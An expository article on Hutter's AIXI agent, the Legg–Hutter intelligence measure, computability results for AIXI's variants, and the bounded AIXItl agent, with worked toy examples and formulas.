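# AIXI and its computable approximations: whether more compute brings more intelligence, and at what rate

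## AIXI and the intelligence score it maximises

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to earn reward in an environment it knows nothing about beforehand, except that some computer program could simulate it. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines decision theory, which finds the best action when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which supplies probabilities when they are unknown. The name joins AI to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for a weighted mixture of all the environments the agent might be in.

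*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the mathematics behind AIXI to define an intelligence score for any agent, whether a program or a person. AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it.

### Actions, percepts and rewards

In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept. The percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. The agent can use the entire history of actions and percepts to choose its next action. Only the reward specifies the agent's goal.

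Legg and Hutter's example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses the number of heads: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess wins both coins. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time and each of the other guesses wins a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, a guess of 2 wins more often, and a good agent should notice this after some rounds and switch.

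An agent that knew the bias from the start would have nothing to learn. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) treats that case as unremarkable because, if the environment is known and the actions, percepts and lifetime are finite, a computer can in principle evaluate every possible behaviour and keep the best. AIXI is designed for an agent that does not know its environment. It considers every computable environment at once. Each environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. These environments can involve chance, because a program can compute the probabilities of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result.

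### Weighing environments by program length

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Hutter follows Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 58 as the fifth number, and that people reject it because it is complicated, even though it fits the first four.

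To turn simplicity into a number, one first fixes a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine U print it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

An environment's complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros, for example, has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of random coin flips almost always has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to a different reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines, but this can still change which of two agents scores higher.

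Each extra bit then halves an environment's weight, so that an environment μ starts with weight 2^(−K(μ)). These starting weights are the universal prior. Solomonoff had reached the same idea by way of coin flips. Feed the reference machine a stream of fair coin flips as its program, and ask how likely the output is to begin with a given string x. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the answer is a sum over all the programs whose output begins with x:

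$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)} \;\ge\; 2^{-K(x)}$$

The shortest such program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)), so simple strings get high probability. The sum here counts every program. Counting each environment only once, using the length of its shortest program, gives the same result up to a constant factor, and the literature on AIXI uses both forms.

The case for this prior rests largely on how well it predicts. Suppose that a program generates an endless sequence of bits, and that a predictor uses ξ to guess each bit from those before it. Its error at each step is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability it gave to the bit that came. Hutter shows that the sum of these errors over the whole sequence is at most about 0.35 times the sequence's complexity. For a sequence of complexity 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 347. Each time the predictor gives the true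 bit a probability below one half, it adds more than a quarter to the sum, so it can do this fewer than 1,400 times in the whole sequence. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sequences that involve chance.

The weights add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without printing anything, so they form what is called a semimeasure. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies the consequences of treating the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies.

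### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes a simple version of the agent in one line. In cycle k, with m as the last cycle of its life, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over programs q, the candidate environments. The condition beneath it keeps only the programs that print exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to o_m r_m when given the actions a₁ to a_m. Each of these programs adds its weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) to the sum. The first part of the percept string has already happened, so programs that would have printed a different past are excluded. AIXI learns only by this elimination. The rest of the string is one possible future, and the sum gives the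 weight of that future.

The square bracket holds the total reward the agent would collect in that future. To its left, maximising and averaging alternate. The calculation starts at the last cycle, where it averages the reward over the percepts that might follow each possible action and keeps the action with the highest average. It then steps back one cycle and does the same, except that each percept now carries the value of the best action that can follow it. This continues back to the present, where "arg max" returns the best action rather than its value. The two operations alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action. If all the maximising were to the left of the averaging, the agent would have to commit to a fixed list of actions before seeing any of the percepts.

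The agent's horizon, h, is the number of cycles it plans over, m − k + 1. Hutter's 2003 paper calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. An agent with a horizon of one maximises only the next reward, so it would play chess very badly, because the reward comes at the end of the game. Legg and Hutter say that a horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess.

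### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose the reference machine has only four programs. The agent has two actions, left and right, and runs for two cycles. It observes only its reward.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 3 bits | 1/8 | prints nothing | prints nothing |

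D never produces a percept, so it matches no possible future and drops out of the sum. With a horizon of one, left is worth 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.45 and right is worth 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, so the agent goes left.

With a horizon of two, the agent goes right first instead of left. If it goes left first, it collects 0.45 on average in the first cycle. A reward of 0.6 leaves A and B possible, and the best second action is left again, which adds another 0.45. A reward of 0 leaves only C, and the agent switches to right, which adds 0.125. The total is 1.025. If the agent goes right first, it collects 0.375 on average in the first cycle. A reward of 0 leaves only A, and switching to left adds 0.3. A reward of 1 leaves B and C, and going right again adds 0.375. The total is 1.05, which is higher than for going left first.

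AIXI gives up some immediate reward by going right because it learns more there about which environment it is in. The formula needs no separate rule for exploration, because its averages already include how this information makes up for the lost reward one cycle later.

Suppose the reward is 1. Environment A no longer matches the history. B and C keep their weights of 1/4 and 1/8, which are 2/3 and 1/3 of the total remaining weight. If the reward had been 0, the agent would have been certain of A.

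### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula takes this phrase piece by piece:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, and V is the total reward it can expect to earn in environment μ. The sum runs over all computable environments in which total reward never exceeds 1, a limit that removes the need to set a horizon. The weights also sum to at most 1, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

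Legg and Hutter compare several simple agents to see whether the formula ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit even obvious regularities. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because chess is only one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue does nothing useful in the others. An agent that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each observation and action scores higher than both. Its score rises if the table covers the previous two steps, and rises further if the agent plans two steps ahead. These comparisons are informal arguments more than proofs, and Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher.

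The intelligence score is an agent's average reward over many weighted environments, which equals its reward in a single environment that is their weighted mixture. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture. AIXI therefore has the highest score by construction, provided that the agent and the score use the same weights and hence, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) specifies, the same reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves the equivalence in a short proposition and calls the closely related result about Pareto optimality unsurprising, given how Legg and Hutter defined the score. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent, and it will not persuade anyone who doubts that average reward under this prior captures intelligence.

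The best average is also compatible with poor results in particular places. The toy case shows how, if one takes the weighted total over A, B and C as a miniature score (halving every reward would keep totals below 1 and change no ranking):

| Strategy | Earns in A | Earns in B | Earns in C | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI: right first, then adapt | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Left first, then adapt | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.025 |
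| Left both times | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Random | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.825 |

In environment A, the most likely of the three, AIXI earns half as much as the agent that always goes left, and no more than the random agent earns on average. It makes up for this in B and C.

Sometimes no agent could avoid such losses. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, or to "hell", with no reward ever again. The environments differ only in which action leads where, so an agent that cannot tell them apart must fail completely in one of them. Hutter does prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a fairly weak guarantee that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers once conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally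 in any computable environment, but this turned out to be false for some choices of prior.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

The toy calculation assumed that environment D would stay silent. Suppose instead that D first checks the even numbers above 2 in order, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it starts giving a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, and D enters the sum with weight 1/8. Going left first is then worth 1.275 and going right first 1.175, so the agent should go left. If the search never ends, right remains the better choice. The agent's first action therefore depends on whether D's search program runs forever.

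Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can answer that kind of question, which is known as the halting problem. Suppose a checker could correctly report whether any program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that submits its own text to the checker and does the opposite of what it reports, looping forever if the report is "stops" and stopping if the report is "runs forever". Either report would be wrong, so no such checker exists. A proof may settle whether any one search ends, including D's, but the universal prior gives some weight to every search that a program can carry out.

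Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable for the same reason. If a 500-bit program prints x, then K(x) is at most 500. To show that K(x) is exactly 500, someone would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those will still be running. With more computing time they may find a lower upper bound, but they can never confirm that it equals K(x).

The prediction bound also implies that no computer can calculate the predictor's probabilities, on which AIXI bases its choices. If a computer could, a short program could generate a sequence by always printing a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of about one half or less. That sequence would be computable, so the bound would require the probability assigned to each coming bit to approach one, which contradicts how the program chooses the bits.

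The score cannot be computed exactly, even for a simple agent whose every move is predictable, because its weights depend on the Kolmogorov complexity K, which is itself incomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating random programs, using them as environments, and averaging the agent's results. Legg (2011) pursued this approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and warned that a practical test does not follow directly from the measure because it is "only asymptotically computable".

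Researchers can still write computable agents that approximate AIXI and give them more or less time to run, but the score does not account for that time. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition, reasoning that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. An agent's reward and the computation it uses are therefore separate quantities, and the relation between them can be studied. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that suitable algorithms are sure to improve with more compute, but that brute-force versions would need "very rapidly growing compute resources" for linear gains in intelligence. This raises the questions of whether computable versions of AIXI do improve as their compute grows, and how much compute each further gain requires.

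## Which versions of AIXI can be approximated by a computer

No computer can calculate exactly what AIXI would do, but one might approximate AIXI's choices more closely the longer it runs. Whether this is possible depends on details that an informal description of AIXI leaves out, such as how the agent counts rewards from an environment that may stop responding. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter analyzed these cases in three papers between 2015 and 2017.

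### Computable, lower semicomputable and limit computable

A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested precision. For example, π is computable because a program can calculate its first hundred decimal places, or its first million, and then stop.

A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce lower bounds that converge to it. One example is the probability that a program written by coin flips eventually stops. A computer can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of ℓ bits stops. If the total has reached 0.4 after a day, the probability is at least 0.4. But some of the programs still running may stop later, so the probability could be 0.41 or 0.9.

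Limit computability is a weaker requirement. The answers may change in either direction as long as they eventually settle on the correct one. For example, a computer can run a program and answer "no" to the question of whether it ever stops, then switch to "yes" if it does. The answer changes at most once and is eventually correct.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever someone interrupts it. The answer will be close to the correct one if the procedure has run for long enough, but there is no general way to tell how long that is. If a formula gave a safe waiting time for every program, one could run any program for that time, see whether it had stopped, and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

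These classes are the lowest levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. "There is a step at which this program stops" is on the first level. "For every input, there is a step at which this program stops" is on the second. No computer can answer all questions of this second kind, even in the limit, without a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program stops.

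### The prior and its predictions

A string's probability under the universal prior, ξ(x), is lower semicomputable, as Leike and Hutter note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). A computer approximates ξ(x) from below by again running all programs in parallel, this time adding each program's weight to a running total once it has printed x.

To predict the next bit, however, an agent needs a conditional probability, which is a quotient of two such sums:

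$$\xi(1 \mid x) = \frac{\xi(x1)}{\xi(x)}$$

Both sums can only grow, but the quotient can move either way. Suppose the programs found so far that print x have a total weight of 1/4, and those that continue with a 1 make up half of it. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 50%. If the search next finds a program of weight 1/8 that prints x and continues with a 0, the estimate drops to 33%. If it then finds one of weight 1/4 that continues with a 1, the estimate rises to 60%. Leike and Hutter prove that the conditional probability is limit computable, and that no program can approach it steadily from below or from above.

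Small changes to the prior can affect whether it is limit computable. Some programs print x and a little more, then run forever without printing anything else. Leike and Hutter show that if these programs are excluded, the resulting prior is not even limit computable on some reference machines. Deciding whether to include a program requires knowing whether, for every length, there is a step by which it has printed that many symbols, which is a question at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Solomonoff instead rescaled the probabilities at each prediction step so that they add up to 1. This version remains limit computable and predicts just as well.

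### No computable predictor is universal

Hilary Putnam proved in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise inductive reasoning, that no computable predictor learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the argument for ξ's uncomputability applies to every computable predictor. Always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

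Laplace's rule of succession, for example, estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as the number of ones so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. Suppose we always write the bit the rule rates less likely, and a 0 when the two are equally likely. The first estimate is 1/2, so we write a 0. The rule now gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we write a 1. That brings the probability back to 1/2, and we write a 0. The sequence is 010101…, one of the simplest patterns, yet Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. A predictor that also checks for alternation would learn this sequence, but the same procedure would then produce another one that it fails to predict.

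The argument applies to every approximation of the universal predictor that stops after a fixed amount of computing, because each is a computable predictor. More computing changes which sequences defeat the predictor, but there are always some. These sequences do not have to be very complex, because a program that generates one needs only a copy of the predictor and a few more instructions. A brute-force predictor has a short program even if it is allowed a huge amount of computing.

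Solomonoff, and later Leonid Levin, tried to get around this by allowing programs that may never finish their answers. A mixture of all lower semicomputable priors is itself lower semicomputable, whereas a mixture of all computable predictors is not computable. Sterkenburg extends Putnam's argument to conclude that this attempt fails too, and Leike and Hutter (2017) credit him with the proof in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. Suppose a program could approximate the universal predictor's probabilities from below. It could then search for a continuation after which the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least one half, confirm this in finite time, and write 0 as the next bit. Repeating this would produce a computable sequence on which the predictor infinitely often gives the true bit a probability of one half or less. This is a contradiction, because the probabilities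 it gives the true bits must converge to 1 on every computable sequence.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first does something else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing with its policy, while the environment's weight in the prior would keep the expected reward from departing from it above a fixed positive amount. AIXI would therefore have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction, so AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. For a computable approximation, the corresponding environment exists without contradiction, and the agent never receives any reward there.

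How computable an ideal of intelligence should be is partly a matter of choice. Leike and Hutter require limit computability, because otherwise the model would be "useless to guide practical research". A stricter requirement could include a known error or a reasonable running time, but Putnam's argument shows that requiring full computability already rules out every universal predictor. A weaker requirement would allow agents that use a halting oracle. No series of ordinary computations leads to such an agent, so a result about it may not apply to agents that people can build. Limit computability is a sensible requirement, but it guarantees little in practice, because a procedure that converges at an unknown speed may still be far from its limit at any given compute budget.

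### Ties between actions

AIXI chooses the action with the highest value, meaning the total reward it can expect after taking that action. Suppose a computer can produce estimates that converge to these values. If one action is even slightly better than the rest, its estimate will eventually stay the highest, and the computer's choice will stop changing. If two actions tie for the highest value, their estimates may keep changing order, for example from 0.47 and 0.46 to 0.48 and 0.49, then to 0.497 and 0.495, so the computer may never settle on one action.

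Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which finding ties is as hard as a second-level question. One action, β, always gives a reward of 1. The other, α, depends on a number i that the agent does not know, and gives a reward of 1 only if a given program stops on input i. If the program stops on every input, the two actions are equally good. If it runs forever on even one input, β is slightly better. An agent that prefers α in a tie must therefore choose α exactly when the program stops on every input, and no computer can determine that even in the limit. An agent that always chose β would get just as much reward without computing anything. The difficulty comes from requiring one definite answer in a tie, and it does not reduce the agent's reward. For any given history, an agent that ran for long enough would choose only among the best actions, even if it kept switching between them.

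Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by accepting any agent whose value is always within some small ε of the best possible. To see why this helps, suppose the computer changes its choice only when another action looks better by more than a fixed margin. Once every estimate is off by at most a quarter of that margin, each switch must be to an action that is better by at least half the margin. This can happen only finitely many times, so the choice settles. Leike and Hutter's own construction instead rounds the values to a grid. The ε can also shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate, so they do not consider it much of a restriction.

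An ε-optimal agent can still be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter build a reference machine whose prior gives a large weight to an environment where the agent chooses between two actions after a signal that stands for some program. One action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment produces no further output. The two actions' values differ by at least 1/8, so an agent within 1/9 of optimal has to choose correctly, which solves the halting problem.

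This difficulty comes from the prior, not from planning. If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never stops responding, a computer can find an ε-optimal policy with a known error. For example, if each reward counts 0.9 times as much as one a cycle earlier, rewards more than 44 cycles away make up less than 1% of the total, and the agent can ignore them.

### Environments that stop responding

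Weighting later rewards less in this way is called discounting, and it allows an agent to plan over an infinite future. Hutter's original definition of AIXI's value in that case, the iterative value, has an odd consequence. Write ν for the probability that an environment returns the percepts e in response to the actions a, and γ for the discount. Leaving out a constant factor, the iterative value W and the recursive value V that Leike and Hutter prefer are, at the start of the agent's life,

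$$W=\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma_k r_k \qquad\quad V=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:k}}\nu(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})\,\gamma_k r_k$$

In V, a reward in cycle k counts if the environment lasts until cycle k. In W, it counts only if the environment lasts until cycle m, where m goes to infinity. Leike and Hutter describe W as conditioning on surviving forever.

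Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a small reward, such as 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent that maximizes the recursive value chooses the first action. The iterative value of that action is zero because the environment always ends after it, so an agent that maximizes the iterative value chooses the second. Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether an agent should expect its environment to end, but the universal prior assigns some probability to this, so the two definitions differ for AIXI.

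The iterative and recursive values also differ in how well a computer can approach them. As m grows, the iterative value gains new rewards but loses the rewards of every future that has ended, so it can rise and fall. For each m, the computer is also still searching for the programs that produce the percepts, so it would have to take one limit inside another. In the recursive value, an additional cycle can only add reward, because rewards are never negative. Finding another program never lowers the total either, so a single computation can add cycles and search for programs together. To get the value after a given history, the agent divides this total by the probability of the history, which makes the value limit computable.

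### What Leike and Hutter proved for each version

The table gives the results from Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper on AIXI. The middle column shows what is enough to approach each agent in the limit, and the last column shows the hardest kind of question the agent must answer on at least one reference machine.

| Version of AIXI | Enough to approach it in the limit | At least as hard as asking |
|---|---|---|
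| Within ε, finite lifetime | An ordinary computer | whether a program stops |
| Within ε, discounted, recursive value | An ordinary computer | whether a program stops |
| Within ε, discounted, iterative value | A halting oracle | whether it stops on every input |
| Exact, finite lifetime | A halting oracle | whether a program stops |
| Exact, discounted, recursive value | A halting oracle | whether a program stops |
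| Exact, discounted, iterative value | An oracle one level higher | whether it stops on every input |

For a finite lifetime, the bounds are the same with either value. All entries in the last column depend on specially built reference machines, and Leike and Hutter leave open whether the bounds could be made to hold for every machine.

In the abstracts of both their papers on AIXI, Leike and Hutter write without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable. Their theorems prove this only for the iterative value with discounting, and only on some machines, where it also holds for the ε-optimal agent. For the exact agent with the recursive value, or with a finite lifetime, they prove only that computing it is at least as hard as the halting problem. The halting problem is limit computable, so whether these agents are limit computable remains open. The environment with α and β shows that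 exact optimal agents are not limit computable in general, but AIXI's mixture is a different environment, and exact ties may be rare in it. Leike and Hutter list as an open problem whether iterative AIXI could have only finitely many ties on some machine, which would lower the upper bound.

In 2003, Hutter described AIXI as "incomputable, or more precisely, only asymptotically computable". His formula at the time used a finite lifetime, and later results mostly support his description for that case. A computer's estimates of each action's value converge to the correct value, and its choice eventually stops changing if one action is strictly the best.

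An agent that a computer can approximate may have a guarantee that AIXI lacks. AIXI sometimes explores too little to become optimal. BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore, explores for a period whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount, and otherwise acts as AIXI would. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version. In every computable environment, including ones that involve chance, the gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. This requires discounting that keeps the planning horizon from growing too fast, and a constant discount rate is enough.

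### What can be approached from below

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, write that the algorithms they have in mind "approximate AIXI from below". This is exactly right for both the prior probability of a string and the best average reward an agent can achieve under the universal prior, measured before the first cycle with the recursive value.

The toy case of environments A, B and C shows why. Suppose a computer has so far found only A, with weight 1/2. The best plan is to go left twice, which earns 1.2 in A and contributes 0.6 to the weighted total. Rewards are never negative, so environments not yet found cannot reduce this figure, and 0.6 is a lower bound on the plan's true total, which is 0.9. Once the computer finds B, the best plan is still to go left twice, and the bound rises to 0.9. After it finds C, the best plan changes to going right first and then adapting, and the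 bound rises to 1.05, AIXI's own total. With the full prior, there are always more environments to find, and the bound keeps rising towards AIXI's value, but nothing shows how far below that value it still is.

Once an agent is in the middle of its life, the value of an action is a total divided by the probability of the history so far. A computer can approximate both only from below, so its estimate of the value can be too high. An action is not a quantity, so a computer cannot approximate it from below at all. Predictions, values and ε-optimal choices do converge in the limit, provided that the agent uses the recursive value or has a finite lifetime. Hutter's AIXItl, the time- and length-bounded agent, is an attempt to maintain a lower bound on the agent's value in every later cycle as well.

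## AIXItl, the time- and length-bounded agent

AI research assumes that some program can choose sensible actions on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Hutter builds a computable version of AIXI on this assumption. He supposes that the program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per cycle, and that nobody knows which program it is. He wants to specify an agent that anyone could write down today and that does at least as well as that program.

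Ideally this agent would also need only t steps per cycle, but Hutter suspects that no such agent exists, just as no computable predictor is universal. He settles for about 2^l · t steps, which is enough to run every program of up to l bits and use the best output. He compares this to typing monkeys, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare, and the hard part is identifying the best output.

### Averaging over bounded environments

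Hutter first tries the obvious change to AIXI, which is to keep its formula and leave out every environment that exceeds the limits. If ρ stands for an environment program, ℓ(ρ) for its length and t(ρ) for its running time, the bounded mixture is

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})=\sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\;t(\rho)\le t}2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})$$

where ρ(e ‖ a) is the probability that the environment returns the percepts e in response to the actions a. As l and t grow, this becomes the universal prior. Hutter thinks that many tasks fit within reasonable limits, such as classifying examples or minimising a function that is easy to evaluate. A game against a sophisticated opponent may not fit, because the environment then includes the opponent's reasoning. The chemistry of biomolecules may not fit either.

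To choose an action, the agent considers every possible future up to its horizon. Each cycle multiplies the number of futures by the number of actions |A| times the number of percepts |E|. For each future, the agent runs about 2^l programs for up to t steps each, so the cost per decision is of order

$$2^{l}\cdot t\cdot\left(|\mathcal A|\cdot|\mathcal E|\right)^{h}$$

With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 10, there are about a million possible futures. Limiting programs to 20 bits allows about a million of them. If running each program on each future takes 1,000 steps, a single decision takes about 10^15 steps.

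Hutter compares this with a planner that already knows the environment. The planner runs one program instead of 2^l, but if it searches by brute force, it still has to examine every future. The mixture agent can therefore match any such planner with 2^l times the computation. In chess, this makes it superior only to players that examine every line of play. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking four moves ahead for each side means examining roughly 650 billion lines, so such a player is very weak if it has to move in a reasonable time. Hutter concludes that the mixture agent would be "practically useless" even if the factor 2^l did not matter.

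Good chess programs avoid most of this search, for example by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice of move. The mixture agent has no such shortcuts, because the limits apply to its models of the environment and its planning method stays the same. It also restarts its calculation in every cycle, whereas Hutter believes that practically every interesting AI system reuses earlier work. The mixture is more useful for predicting a sequence of bits, where a horizon of one is enough. For that task, the competing predictors include all those of up to l bits and t/2 steps that do not reuse work from earlier bits.

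### Choosing among bounded policies

AIXItl instead limits the length and computation time of policies. A candidate is any program that reads the history and outputs an action, so it could be a chess engine, a brute-force planner or a table of responses. Candidates can also store results between cycles. A short, quick policy may do well in an environment that would take far too long to simulate, just as a person can decide to carry an umbrella without simulating the atmosphere.

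AIXItl runs all the candidates and then needs a way to choose among their actions. Ideally it would compare the reward that each candidate would earn, on average under the universal prior, if it controlled the agent from then on. No computer can calculate this value exactly. Hutter therefore requires each candidate to output a second number along with its action, w, which serves as a claim about its own value. On its own this would not help, because a program that always printed a billion would win every time. Hutter admits only valid candidates, those that never overclaim:

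$$w_k\le V^{p}_k\quad\text{for every cycle }k\text{ and every possible history}$$

Here V is the true value of candidate p. AIXItl needs a mathematical proof that a candidate is valid, because the condition covers every history that could occur and test runs cannot check them all.

Candidates with such proofs exist, because a computer can approach the best possible value from below. A program can search for environments for a fixed number of steps, then output the lower bound it has reached and the matching action. This bound is a valid claim by construction, and a long enough search brings it arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

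Later in the agent's life, dividing by the probability of the history could make a claim too high, so Hutter leaves out the division. In the toy case from the beginning, suppose the agent has gone right and received a reward of 1, which leaves environments B and C. Going right again then adds 0.375 to the weighted total. A candidate that has found only B can claim 0.25, and its claim can never become too high as it finds more environments. Every candidate would divide by the same number because the history is the same, so leaving out the division does not change their order.

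The toy case also shows how AIXItl chooses among candidates. The table lists four at the start of the agent's life, with a horizon of two, and each calculates its claim from only some of the environments.

| Policy | Environments counted | Claim | True value | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left both times | A | 0.6 | 0.9 | yes |
| Left both times | A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| Right first, then adapt | B and C | 0.75 | 1.05 | yes |
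| Right first, then adapt | B, as if certain | 2 | 1.05 | no |

AIXItl goes left, because 0.9 is the highest valid claim. The two candidates that go right have a better policy, but one claims too low a value and the other is inadmissible. If the limits were high enough to admit a candidate that counted all three environments, its claim of 1.05 would win and AIXItl would go right.

### The proof search and its cost

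AIXItl has a third limit, l_P, on the length of proofs. Before its first cycle, it writes out every string of l_P bits and checks whether the string is a proof, in a fixed system of logic, that some program is valid. It keeps the programs it finds proofs for, except those longer than l bits. In each cycle, if a remaining program has not produced its output after t steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its claim for that cycle to 0.

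The agent then starts to act. In each cycle it runs all the remaining candidates on the history, carries out the action that comes with the highest claim, and receives the next percept. The winning candidate may change from cycle to cycle, so the agent's past actions may differ from those a given candidate would have output. Each candidate therefore receives the actual past actions as part of its input.

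The proof search takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and each cycle after that takes on the order of 2^l · t. With limits of 20 bits for programs, 1,000 steps for running time and 100 bits for proofs, the search takes about 10^34 steps and each cycle about 10^9, ignoring constant factors. The agent would have to run for about 10^25 cycles before they had taken as many steps as the search. Realistic limits would make the difference larger, because a statement that a program is valid has to contain the program, and Hutter expects its proof to be much longer still.

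The search does not depend on the environment, so it has to happen only once. Hutter illustrates how it might be useful with RSA, an encryption method that is secure because nobody knows a fast way to find the prime factors of a very large number. A short program can decrypt any RSA message if it has time to search for the factors, so AIXI, which has unlimited computation, would need very little data to learn decryption. AIXItl could decrypt messages within t steps per cycle only if it already had the factors. In theory, a long enough setup would find them, but Hutter notes that no practical setup time is sufficient.

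The computation time per cycle no longer depends on the number of actions and percepts raised to the power h. But each candidate must do its own planning within t steps, and one that plans by brute force would still need a very large t.

### What the theorem compares

Hutter calls one program "effectively more or equally intelligent" than another if the first program's claim is at least as high as the second's in every cycle, whatever the history. Many pairs of programs can't be ranked this way, because each makes the higher claim after some histories. Hutter proves that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and can be proved valid in at most l_P bits.

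Like AIXI's top score, this result follows almost directly from the definitions, because every such program is among the candidates and AIXItl always adopts the highest claim. The result concerns claims rather than rewards, so it does not settle whether AIXItl's Legg–Hutter score rises with l and t.

In his abstract, Hutter describes AIXItl as "effectively more intelligent than any other time t and length l bounded agent". The theorem compares AIXItl only with programs that use far less computing power, so it does not show that AIXItl makes the best possible use of its own. With limits of 20 bits and 1,000 steps, AIXItl takes about a billion steps per cycle and beats programs that take at most a thousand. The theorem does not rule out that a single good program allowed a billion steps would do much better. AIXItl also exceeds its own time limit t by a factor of about 2^l, although its program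 can be very short, since it consists of a fixed text and the three limits.

A fairer comparison would count everything the agent computes. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) does this for agents that can do a limited amount of work, and its total includes reading observations and deciding which computations to perform. On how to choose computations, it refers to research on bounded optimality, which looks for the best program a given machine can run. AIXItl makes hardly any such choice, because it runs every admitted candidate in every cycle.

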